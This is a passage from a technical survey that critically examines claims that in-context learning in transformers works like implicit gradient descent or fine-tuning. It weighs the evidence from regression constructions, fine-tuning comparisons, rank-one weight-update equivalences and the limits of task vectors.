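with $n$ the number of demonstrations. For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77 with twenty demonstrations, but only 0.12 and 0.25 with two. The layer takes larger steps where the inputs vary little, and it is more cautious when it has few examples. These step sizes are part of the network's weights, so training has to fit them to one distribution of problems and one number of examples.

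The theorems are weaker for deeper networks. With certain weights set to zero, a linear transformer with $L$ layers performs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues show that some such settings are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. In their experiments with three layers, the loss at these points was close to zero, so they may be the best settings, but this has not been proved.

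Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, built a more complicated circuit, which according to von Oswald and colleagues uses several layers, including feed-forward parts, to perform a single gradient step with weight decay. They add that it isn't clear that training finds the weights this circuit needs. Shen and colleagues report that Akyürek's group saw behaviour like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares, which solves the regression problem directly. The von Oswald group instead thinks that larger models run improved gradient descent. The two algorithms are hard to tell apart on easy regression problems, since enough good gradient steps also reach the least-squares solution.

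Softmax attention matches gradient descent less closely than linear attention does. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax head could not reach the performance of one gradient step. For small scores, $\exp(s)$ is roughly $1+s$, so softmax adds a constant to every attention weight. A second head can subtract this constant, and the trained two-head networks did roughly that. They came much closer to gradient descent but still fell short of linear attention.

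### Softmax attention as a kernel step

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, handle softmax by changing what the gradient descent acts on. In their classification problem, each input is a point on a sphere and belongs to the class with the nearest hidden centre. The model gets labelled points and has to classify a new one, $x_q$.

For a classifier that starts from zero weights, one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss gives the class scores

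$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),$$

where $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Linear attention can compute this sum. Replacing the dot product with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, gives a gradient step in a space of longer vectors, as in Ren and Liu's derivation. For inputs of length one, the common radial basis function kernel is proportional to $\exp(x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. These are the terms that softmax attention adds up, apart from the division by their total.

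Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context:

$$\eta(X) \propto \frac{n}{\sum_i \exp(x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2)}.$$

The adaptive rate is smaller when many labelled points are close to the query. In the reported experiments, one-layer, one-head networks trained on the task used the predicted solutions with both linear and softmax attention. Softmax attention did better on difficult versions of the task, and it needed both the kernel and the adaptive rate to do so.

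This is better evidence about real attention than the linear results, but it does little to distinguish gradient descent from blending. With the softmax division, the step gives an average of the labels weighted by similarity, which attention computes under either interpretation. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same observation about a single attention layer that starts from zero. They say it is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby examples. They argue that the gradient view is more useful for deeper networks, where each layer can correct the previous layer's errors.

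The adaptive rate changes with the query, which is the same drawback that Ren and Liu's normalising factor has. The feature space of the radial basis function kernel also has infinitely many dimensions, so no vector of 4,096 numbers can hold every function that the step might produce. To keep the result of the step for future queries, a model would generally have to keep the examples themselves. If pretrained models did learn this way, a task vector would at best summarise the trained classifier.

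### From regression networks to LLaMA

The networks discussed so far were trained directly for in-context learning, on the same kind of problems they were tested on. Shen and colleagues doubt that ordinary pretraining leads to the same algorithm, and they also compare the weights.

The key and query matrices in the construction are almost entirely zeros. If inputs and outputs each have 4,096 numbers, the width of LLaMA-7B's hidden state, each matrix has 4,096 ones among 67 million entries, so more than 99.99% of it is zero. The value matrix should be about 75% zeros. Shen and colleagues counted LLaMA's weights below a small threshold as zeros and found a much smaller share of zeros in all three matrices.

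This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a dense matrix could perform the same gradient step. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, the layer's output depends only on certain products of its matrices. Replacing $I$ with a rotation matrix $R$ in both $W_K$ and $W_Q$ leaves every dot product unchanged, because $R^TR = I$, and $R$ usually has no zeros. If the model also stored inputs and outputs along rotated directions, instead of in separate halves of the vector, the remaining zeros would disappear too.

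Shen and colleagues also object that $P = \frac{\eta}{N}I$ changes with the number of demonstrations and becomes infinite when there are none. This is a fair objection to the literal construction, because a model's weights can't change from prompt to prompt. Softmax attention would partly solve the problem, since its attention weights sum to one for any number of demonstrations.

Finally, Shen and colleagues tested checkpoints of GPT-J saved between training steps 310,000 and 380,000 on four classification datasets, with eight demonstrations. The key, query and value weights kept changing, but in-context accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that a family of weights supports in-context learning, so proving an equivalence for one choice of weights is not enough. This is right but limited, because many different weights can also carry out the same gradient step.

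### Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning

Another approach is to fine-tune a real model on the demonstrations and check whether the result resembles in-context learning. In the regression work, the transformer uses gradient descent to train a small linear model that exists only implicitly in its activations, whereas Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls the latter the strong correspondence and points out that the two kinds of gradient have very little in common.

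Dai and colleagues used GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification datasets, with up to 32 demonstrations. They made the fine-tuning as similar to in-context learning as they could. It updated only the key and value matrices, used the same examples in the same order and took one step per example. They then compared the two methods in four ways, with these averages over the datasets:

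| What the measure compares | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the queries corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also corrects | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Changes in the attention output at the last token (cosine) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0, for random changes |
| Attention scores on the query's tokens (cosine) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355, before fine-tuning |
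| Ranking of the training tokens by attention (Kendall correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0, for random attention |

A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt to attend to, so for the last row Dai and colleagues used dot products between the test token's query vector and the query vectors saved from the training examples.

They regard these results as strong evidence that in-context learning is a kind of implicit fine-tuning. The 85.6% is less impressive given in-context learning's overall accuracy. In the 1.3B model, average accuracy was 55.4% with the query alone, 64.2% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with demonstrations. A method that answers most queries correctly will also answer most of the queries that fine-tuning corrected. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, in-context learning recovered 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections, slightly below its overall accuracy of 92.7%.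 The corrected queries may be harder than average, but this figure alone doesn't show that the two methods work alike.

### Flawed measures and untrained models

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how the attention outputs were compared. Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length one before subtracting the output for the query alone. Suppose that this output is $z$, and that in-context learning and fine-tuning add random vectors $r$ and $r'$, unrelated to $z$ and to each other, with squared lengths three times that of $z$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling and subtracting, the two changes are

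$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25 even though the original changes had nothing in common. That is higher than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the average in the 1.3B model drops from 0.187 to 0.102.

The comparison of attention scores has a different problem. It uses the scores themselves, so it counts anything both methods leave unchanged as similarity. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead.

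They also ran both corrected measures on untrained models, which can't learn in context. The averages below are calculated from their published scores on five datasets.

| Model | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation pretrained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, pretraining makes no difference, so the similarity can't come from a learning algorithm that the model acquired in pretraining. For attention scores, the pretrained model's similarity is higher on average, but Deutch and colleagues leave this out when they summarize untrained models as doing at least as well.

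The result for untrained models is perhaps unsurprising, because the dual form holds for any weights. If the similarity comes from the architecture, it can't explain why pretrained models learn in context and untrained ones don't.

The second row of Dai's table compares how demonstrations and fine-tuning change attention outputs at the last token, the same kind of activation used in the state vector. The cosine between the two changes is 0.10, so only about 1% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The demonstrations therefore alter these activations mostly in directions that fine-tuning does not. The similarity between two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates would be a useful baseline, and it might also be low. The models in Dai's table were also small, did classification and saw the real query, whereas Li and colleagues use a dummy query.

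### Why lower layers cannot follow the gradient

Backpropagation starts from the loss at the top of the network and works downwards, so the gradient for layer 5 depends on every layer above it. In a forward pass, layer 5 can use only the output of layers 1 to 4, a constraint that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality.

When a layer attends to the tokens of an earlier demonstration, such as "hot → cold", it reads their states at its own level, not the network's final output for them. So if the model wrongly predicted "small" after "hot →", that error never reaches the lower layers.

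To respect the constraint, Deutch and colleagues gave each layer a loss of its own. They convert each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, using the model's final normalisation and output matrix $U$, and add up the cross-entropy losses:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{CE}\big(U(\hat h_i^{\ell}),\, e_{i+1}\big).$$

Here $\hat h_i^\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ at token $i$, and $e_{i+1}$ represents the actual next token. The layer-causal variant of gradient descent blocks the gradient at each layer's input, so no layer's update depends on the layers above. The table shows how similar this variant and ordinary gradient descent each are to in-context learning, averaged over six datasets.

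| Measure | Ordinary | Layer-causal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output, scaled | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Changes in attention output | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention scores | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The variant is more similar to in-context learning on both corrected measures, except on AGNews, a dataset of news topics. But the scores are still low. Deutch and colleagues note that the variant produces larger gradients, which might explain some of the improvement, and that they didn't tune its learning rate. They draw no firm conclusion about it.

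For extracted vectors, the constraint matters more than the variant's scores. With $L = 14$ in Llama-2-7B, neither the upper 18 layers nor the model's final loss can affect the state vector, so it can't consist of parameters trained by backpropagation through the whole model. It could still result from gradient descent on something the lower layers can compute, such as a local loss or a small implicit model, but anyone making that claim would need to specify what it is.

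### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent isn't equivalent to in-context learning, because it ignores the order of the demonstrations, while in-context learning is sensitive to it. They call an algorithm equivalent if, for all demonstrations and queries, the model it trains on the demonstrations gives the same output for the query alone as the original model gives with the demonstrations in its prompt. An equivalent algorithm's outputs would therefore have to change whenever reordering the demonstrations changes the original model's outputs. The same argument applies if gradient descent trains only some of the weights or an implicit model inside the transformer.

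The proof rules out only exact equivalence. A model that ran gradient descent almost perfectly, but with a slight preference for nearby tokens, would also fail the condition. The size of the difference therefore matters, and Shen and colleagues measured it in LLaMA-7B using eight demonstrations from AGNews in ten orders. They calculated how much each vocabulary token's probability varied between orders, then combined the results. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning, including with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch. They found similar results in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

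There is no such proof for SGD, because its result depends on the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the eight examples, measured sensitivity to order every 20 passes, and found that it fell during training. Their experiment doesn't show how sensitive SGD is after a single pass, which is all Dai and colleagues made. Deutch and colleagues reply that applying gradient descent to one example at a time easily meets the objection.

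The effect of example order can depend heavily on the number of passes. For example, a linear model starts with zero weights and learns two examples, $(1,0)\to 1$ and $(0.6, 0.8)\to 0$, by the delta rule with a learning rate of 1. The two possible orders give predictions for the query $(0,1)$ that differ by 0.48 after one pass, 0.17 after two and 0.06 after three, because both orders approach the same weights. Measurements at intervals of 20 passes could easily miss the stage at which order matters most. The results are therefore evidence against in-context learning behaving like SGD run to convergence, but they are weak evidence about a single pass, which is the more plausible comparison for a model that reads its prompt once.

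The test also concerns the whole model, whose upper layers can attend to the demonstrations directly. Order might affect the output through this attention and leave an extracted vector almost unchanged. To check this, one could extract a vector from each of the ten orders and patch it into a run on the query alone. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found unequal weights for different positions, which suggests that order does affect function vectors.

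### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues also compared the predictions of LLaMA-7B with demonstrations in its prompt with those of the same model after fine-tuning on them. They used one, two, four or eight demonstrations from each of four classification datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where the regression work suggested that an implicit model might be. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable tokens two predictions share, and how well the probabilities of the shared tokens agree:

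$$\mathrm{OCS} = \frac{\sum_{t\in O}p_1(t)\,p_2(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in O}p_1(t)^2\,\sum_{t\in O}p_2(t)^2\,(10-|O|)}}.$$

$O$ is the set of shared tokens, and the last factor is 1 when all ten are shared. If eight tokens are shared and have identical probabilities, the score is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

In-context learning and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Two in-context runs with the same demonstrations in different orders resembled each other more than either resembled a fine-tuned model. With only one demonstration, some version of fine-tuning had accuracy similar to in-context learning on each dataset, but the version was different for each dataset, and the probabilities still did not match. The gap stayed about the same from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) up to LLaMA-7B.

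One weakness of the comparison is that 200 passes over a few examples is a poor way to fine-tune. Accuracy after fine-tuning on eight examples was 42% on AGNews and 49% on SST-2, and with 512 examples it rose to 69% and 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting and suggest that in-context learning instead recognises a task and draws on prior knowledge, as Pan and colleagues proposed. In-context learning gets more out of eight examples than this kind of fine-tuning does, but a gradient method that overfits less might come closer.

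Fine-tuned models also didn't match each other. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs shared few of their top tokens, except early in training. If two runs of gradient descent can fail this test, failing it is weak evidence that in-context learning isn't gradient descent. The accuracy gap and the order sensitivity don't depend on this test.

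None of these comparisons includes a patched vector. To test Li and colleagues' claim directly, one could fine-tune a model for a single pass on ten demonstrations, patch a state vector from the same ten into the original model, and compare the two models' predictions on new queries. Repeating this with one demonstration changed would make the test stricter, because if the state vector acts like parameters trained on the demonstrations, the change should shift both models' predictions in the same way.

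## Whether a prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

Comparisons with fine-tuning depend on the fine-tuning method. Another approach is to calculate a change of weights that has exactly the same effect as the demonstrations. Such a change nearly always exists and has a short formula, but the formula gives a different change for each query.

### Added and replaced vectors

A feed-forward layer with an output bias $b'$ adds $b'$ as its last step. Adding a vector $v$ to the hidden state at that point is the same as changing the bias to $b' + v$ for that one token, so a function vector inserted at one layer has the form of a parameter. The same is true of a random vector, so we cannot infer from this equivalence where the vector came from.

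Replacing a hidden state cannot be written as a single bias change, because the amount it adds depends on the state being replaced. If the task vector is $(5,3)$ and the arrow's state in the new run is $(2,1)$, the replacement adds $(3,2)$. If another query has left the arrow's state at $(4,0)$, it adds $(1,3)$. Writing the replacement as parameters would require blocking everything the arrow's state contained and then adding a bias of $(5,3)$. The replacement therefore sets that position to a constant, which deletes information as well as adding it.

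### A rank-one change to one matrix

*Learning without training* applies this idea to the prompt itself. Let $a$ be the vector that the feed-forward part receives at the last token when the model reads the query alone, and $a_C$ the vector it receives when the demonstrations are there too. The feed-forward part first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. To get the effect of the demonstrations without showing them, we need a change $\Delta W$ with

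$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a = W(a_C - a).$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^T}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $a^Ta = \lVert a\rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. This is an outer product, so it has rank one, like a gradient step on a single example. Everything after $W$ in the feed-forward part now receives the same numbers as before and gives the same result.

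Suppose $W$ is the identity, $a = (1,0)$ and $a_C = (1,1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a real transformer, the attention output is also added directly to the hidden state, bypassing the feed-forward part. The patched run lacks the difference $a_C - a$ on that route, so it has to be added to the output bias. In the example, this adds $(0,1)$ to $b'$. *Learning without training* equates this bias change with adding a task vector to the activations.

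Many matrices satisfy the equation, and of these, this rank-one matrix has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Any vector $w$ with $w\cdot a \neq 0$ gives another rank-one solution, $W(a_C-a)\,w^T/(w\cdot a)$. If the first matrix has its own bias, one could instead leave $W$ unchanged and add $W(a_C - a)$ to that bias.

The same calculation gives each layer in a stack its own change to the weight matrix and bias. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs of the patched run and the ordinary run agreed to about $10^{-6}$. Since the two outputs are provably equal, this mainly shows that rounding errors stay small.

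The derivation assumes almost nothing about the model. It holds for untrained weights, for a context that is irrelevant or wrong, and for a recurrent network in place of attention. *Learning without training* tests this last case. With attention, the change in $\Delta W$ from each further context token shrank towards zero, while with the recurrent network it never settled. The paper offers this as a reason why recurrent networks learn less well in context. But attention takes a weighted average, and each new item usually moves an average less as the number of items grows, so some of the shrinking would probably occur without any learning.

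### Other positions and other layers

The original result covered the last token and a simplified layer. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every token, every layer and the usual placement of normalisation. They trained five-layer transformers on linear regression with sequences of 51 tokens, and the calculated outputs closely matched the real ones.

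Extending the equality to every token shows how little it requires. For the prompt "hot → cold, up →", the extension gives a change of weights that makes a layer receiving only the last arrow produce the output it would normally produce at "hot". The formula does this by including a term for the difference between the two tokens, and nobody would describe the resulting change as learning.

Innocenti and Achour also compared the directions of the updates. Within a sequence, the pattern of similarity between tokens looked much the same from layer to layer, but the last token's updates in different layers had no consistent relation. The hidden units of one layer's feed-forward part don't correspond to those of another's, so this lack of relation isn't evidence that each layer learns separately.

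### Llama, Gemma and GPT-J

Llama and Gemma models have no output bias, so other parameters have to account for the attention difference. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, give a general condition for this, which is that some parameters can imitate any change in the feed-forward part's input and others can add any vector to its output.

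| Type of layer | Change on the input side | Change on the output side |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Rank-one, first matrix | Output bias |
| Llama | Rank-one, both input matrices | Rank-one, output matrix |
| Gemma | Rank-one, both input matrices | Scale of the final normalisation |
| GPT-J | None | Output parameters |

The row for GPT-J counts against the view that the rank-one change to the first matrix is the mechanism of in-context learning. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward part of each block in parallel, so the first matrix has no attention output from that block to absorb, yet GPT-J still learns in context.

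Goldwaser and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 and on Falcon-7B. In one test, they prompted the 1-billion-parameter Gemma to write a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. They then generated the forecast without the prompt from a patched model, calculating new weights for every token. With 32-bit numbers, every token matched the original model's output. With the less precise bfloat16 format, 87.5% of tokens matched.

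The disagreements come from Gemma's scale vector. The formula divides by each component of the feed-forward output, some of which are close to zero, so the changes can become huge. A version that puts most of the change into the output matrix raised agreement to 100%. Falcon, which lacks this normalisation step, matched perfectly even in bfloat16. The method also worked on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma with an image in the prompt.

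In theory, changing only the last layer could reproduce the whole effect of the context. This caused numerical problems in practice, but changing the last few layers worked nearly as well as changing all of them. Which layers are changed therefore doesn't show where the model uses the demonstrations. A task could be written into the weights of the last few layers even when patching activations can show that it takes shape in the middle layers.

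### A new update for every query

The matrix in the small example works for the query that gave $a = (1,0)$. Now take a second query with $a' = (0,1)$, and suppose that the demonstrations again add $(0,1)$, so the feed-forward part should receive $(0,2)$. The patched matrix leaves $(0,1)$ as it was. In general,

$$\Delta W\,a' = W(a_C - a)\,\frac{a\cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

which is zero whenever $a'$ is orthogonal to $a$. *Learning without training* calls this property "conservative", since the update disturbs nothing except along the direction of the current query. For a set of trained parameters it would be a defect, because they are supposed to work on new inputs.

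$a_C - a$ can differ even between similar queries, because attention weights depend on the query. The update also becomes outdated as soon as the model writes a token. Goldwaser and colleagues state that their changes don't give a single update that absorbs the context for all queries.

To calculate the update, one first has to run the model with the demonstrations and record its activations, and by then the model has already answered the query. The formula therefore expresses the demonstrations' effect as a change of weights but doesn't predict it.

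(The rank of $\Delta W$ is also a separate matter from the claim that one task vector can express only rank-one mappings. Here the matrix has rank one for any task, because it has to be right for only one input.)

### Fitting one patch to many queries

One can give up exactness and look for a single matrix $M$ that comes close for many queries. If query $k$ has the input $a_k$ and the context adds $\delta_k$, the least-squares solution is

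$$M = \Big(\sum_k W\delta_k\,a_k^T\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_k a_k^T\Big)^{-1},$$

provided the inverse exists. For the two queries above, this gives a matrix with $(0,0)$ in its first row and $(1,1)$ in its second, which is exact for both.

The matrix fails on a third query, $a = (1,1)$. The context adds $(0,1)$ to this query too, but the matrix adds $(0,2)$. Refitting the matrix to all three queries changes its second row to $(0.67, 0.67)$, so it adds 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33 to their second components, where it should add 1 to each. A bias of $(0,1)$ would be exact for all three. A vector suits a constant shift better than a matrix does, but a matrix is needed if the shift varies with the query.

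In a model with 4,096-number states, a matrix $M$ could fit up to 4,096 queries exactly if their inputs were linearly independent, even if the queries had no rule in common. So only queries outside the fitting set are informative. *Learning without training* fitted $M$ to between 1 and 100 queries in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, then tested it on 100 others. $M$ overfitted when it was fitted to few queries, but as the number grew, its outputs on new queries approached those of the model with the full context.

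Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried the same thing in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They fitted a matrix and a vector for each layer. The vector is the average of the $\delta_k$, which is the single vector closest to them in the least-squares sense. This gives a reason for the common practice in activation steering of averaging the difference between activations with and without some instruction and adding that average to later runs.

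Most of the prompts were instructions, such as "Multiply the numbers:", rather than demonstrations. The table gives the scores in percent, which measure similarity of meaning for translation and accuracy for the other tasks.

| What the prompt contained | With the prompt | Patched, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to translate from French | 97.4 | 92.7 |
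| Instruction to translate from Spanish | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Instruction to match countries and capitals | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Invented dictionary with 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| Invented dictionary with 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The arithmetic score is the best of ten fitting steps. For rewriting toxic sentences, the patch lowered toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as much as the instruction did, but its outputs were less similar to the reference rewrites.

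The dictionaries are the most informative test here because their contents can't have been in the pretraining text, so a patch that only identified a known task would fail on them. But Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the patch to questions with the answers included, and its accuracy depended heavily on the wording of those questions. When they reworded the questions about the same entries, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries, and from 100% to 83.3% with four. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

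These patches are closer to trained parameters than anything else in this section, since each is one set of weights meant for many queries. But the researchers trained them, using a learning rate and batches of examples, to match activations from runs that included the prompt. Like the matrix that Kwon and colleagues fitted, the patches show that a fixed change of weights can approximate the prompt's effect, but they don't show that the model computes such a change itself.

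### A loss made to fit the update

The claim in *Learning without training* that successive updates follow gradient descent depends on the loss chosen for each step. Let $a_i$ be the feed-forward part's input after $i$ context tokens, with $a_0 = a$. The update attributed to the next token is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ on the loss

$$\mathcal L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^TW), \qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a^T,$$

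where $W_0$ is the original matrix and the trace multiplies matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds up the products.

In the example, suppose a single token moves the input from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The loss is then minus the entry of $W$ in the second row and first column. It starts at 0, falls to −1 after the update, and would fall to −2 after a second identical step. Like the linear loss for the dual form, it has no minimum, and the task does not require this entry to be as large as possible.

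A more natural loss gives the same steps. Take the squared error

$$\tfrac12\lVert Wa - W_0\,a_{i+1}\rVert^2.$$

After $i$ tokens, the updated matrix satisfies $W_ia = W_0a_i$, so the gradient is $W_0(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a^T$, which is $\Delta_i$ again. This loss has a minimum, and one step with the same learning rate reaches it, so the objection to the unbounded loss does not apply to it.

This does not establish the larger claim that in-context learning works like gradient descent, though. The target $W_0a_{i+1}$ is what the model computes once attention has processed the next token, so the loss measures the distance from the model's own output with more context, not from the demonstrated answers. If the prompt contains the wrong example "hot → small", the step fits its effect just as exactly. Any learning has already happened by the time this "gradient step" begins, because the target depends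 on attention's output. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, the attention layer itself computes the difference between a prediction and a demonstrated answer.

The sequence of steps isn't unique either. An appendix to *Learning without training* gives another method, which removes context tokens one at a time from the front of the prompt and transfers each to the weights. If $W_0$ is the identity and each of two tokens adds $(0,1)$ to the input $(1,0)$, the second row of the final matrix is $(2,1)$ under the first method and $(2,1.5)$ under the appendix's. Both matrices give the correct output $(1,2)$ for this query, but they can't both be the weights the model learned.

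The extension to newer architectures makes the problem more obvious. For Llama, Goldwaser and colleagues write the output matrix's change as a series of gradient steps, one for each context token. Each step, including the first, uses an activation that the model can compute only from the full context, so a learner that reads the demonstrations in order could not take the first step. They call the objective a "pseudo-loss" and concede that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

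*Learning without training* offers one piece of evidence beyond the algebra. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, fine-tuning the feed-forward matrix on one example at a time lowered the test loss much as adding the same examples to the context did. The weight changes from fine-tuning also pointed in similar directions to those equivalent to the added context. These results are some evidence because they could have turned out differently, but the network was trained to do regression in context, and both changes have to move the same matrix towards the same answers. Repeating the comparison in an untrained network, or with wrong answers in the context, would show how much of the similarity comes from learning.

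### Exact updates and task vectors

The exact update reproduces the model's whole output distribution, but only for the query used to calculate it. A task vector loses some accuracy but works on other queries, which makes it more like a parameter.

The weight update may still act much like a bias, which adds the same vector whatever the input. If the model reads "Plum →" and "Corn →" without demonstrations, the feed-forward inputs at the two arrows, $a$ and $a'$, may be quite similar, since the token is the same. The ratio $a\cdot a'/\lVert a\rVert^2$ would then be near one, and the update calculated for "Plum →" would add nearly the same vector to both runs.

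One could test this by calculating the updates for "Plum →" preceded by demonstrations of colours, then applying them to "Corn →" without demonstrations. The test should change only the layers up to the one where task vectors work best, because updates in later layers would also contain the answer "purple". If the model produced "yellow" about as often as it does with a task vector, the exact update's dependence on the query would matter little for tasks like this one.

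## How much of the prompt one vector can carry

If an injected task vector works like a single demonstration, as Dong and colleagues conjecture, there should be tasks that it can't carry, however many demonstrations went into it. In their linear model, one gradient step on a blend with input $u$ and output $v$ gives, up to a constant factor, the rank-one matrix

$$W = v\,u^{T}.$$

Dong and colleagues therefore predict that a task vector will fail when a task contains both a mapping and its inverse, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b".

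The proof is short. Suppose that $W = vu^T$ sends a nonzero vector $x$ to a nonzero vector $y$, and sends $y$ back to $x$. Then

$$y = v\,(u\cdot x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = v\,(u\cdot y),$$

so $x$ and $y$ both lie along $v$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides of $y = cx$ gives $x = cy = c^2x$. So $c$ is 1 or −1, which means that $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both cases can occur, because the matrix $xx^T/\lVert x\rVert^2$ sends $x$ to itself and the negative of that matrix sends $x$ to $-x$.

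### Mappings mixed with their inverses

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction with what they call bijection tasks, whose prompts mix demonstrations of both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Every query still has one right answer. They used Llama-7B with ten demonstrations and also tested each direction separately.

| Task | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
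|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English to Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present to gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present to past perfect | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

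The vector does well when the task is only to uppercase letters or only to lowercase them, but it gets just 55% right when the prompt mixes the two, while ordinary in-context learning gets everything right. The vector comes closer to ordinary in-context learning on two exceptions, scoring 0.98 against 1.00 on copying letters and 0.73 against 0.83 on antonyms. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two cases that the proof allows, treating copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$.

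Mixing the directions also hurts ordinary in-context learning. Its average score over the eight tasks drops from 0.92 on single directions to 0.69 on mixed ones. On past tenses, it drops from 0.98 and 0.99 on the two single directions to 0.52 when they are mixed. Ten separate demonstrations don't have a rank-one limit, so something else must make the mixed prompts hard.

### Where the rank-one argument goes too far

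If the argument is taken literally, the vector shouldn't be able to do some tasks that it can do. Every output of $vu^T$ lies along $v$, so a rank-one matrix can't produce "A" for one query and "B" for another unless the model represents those two letters along the same line. Yet the vector scores 0.91 on converting to upper case. Copying many different letters also requires a matrix of rank far above one. The proof covers only a single pair $x$ and $y$, and each of these tasks has many pairs.

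A defender could say that the pretrained weights do most of the work and that the vector only adds a rank-one change to them. This would explain the successes, but it also removes the limit. Suppose that a model stores each letter in one set of coordinates and its case in another coordinate, with 1 for lower case and −1 for upper case. Let $c$ be the unit vector along the case coordinate. The matrix

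$$I - 2\,cc^{T}$$

reverses the case coordinate and leaves the rest alone, so it swaps the case of every letter in both directions. It is a rank-one change to $I$, the matrix that copies its input. In Dong and colleagues' linear model the prediction starts from zero, so there is no such default to change, but a pretrained model may well have one.

### A dummy query that fixes the direction

The choice of dummy query could also cause the failure. If the extraction prompt ends in "D →", the arrow's hidden state may already reflect that the answer should be in lower case. If this vector is then patched into a run on "f →", it would push the model toward a lower-case letter, and the model would answer "f". This matches the errors that Dong and colleagues describe, in which the model gives the right letter in the wrong case.

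This explanation also predicts roughly the right scores, while the rank-one argument doesn't predict any. If the vector always performed one direction, chosen by the dummy query, and failed on every query from the other, its accuracy on a balanced test would be half its average accuracy on the two separate directions. Over the eight tasks, the predicted and measured averages are both 0.42. The close match is partly luck, since single tasks differ from the estimate by up to 0.14.

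This explanation also fits the exceptions. Copying has no direction for a dummy query to set, and neither do antonyms, because "happy → sad" and "sad → happy" follow the same instruction. The explanation does not require the model to store "sad" as exactly the negative of "happy".

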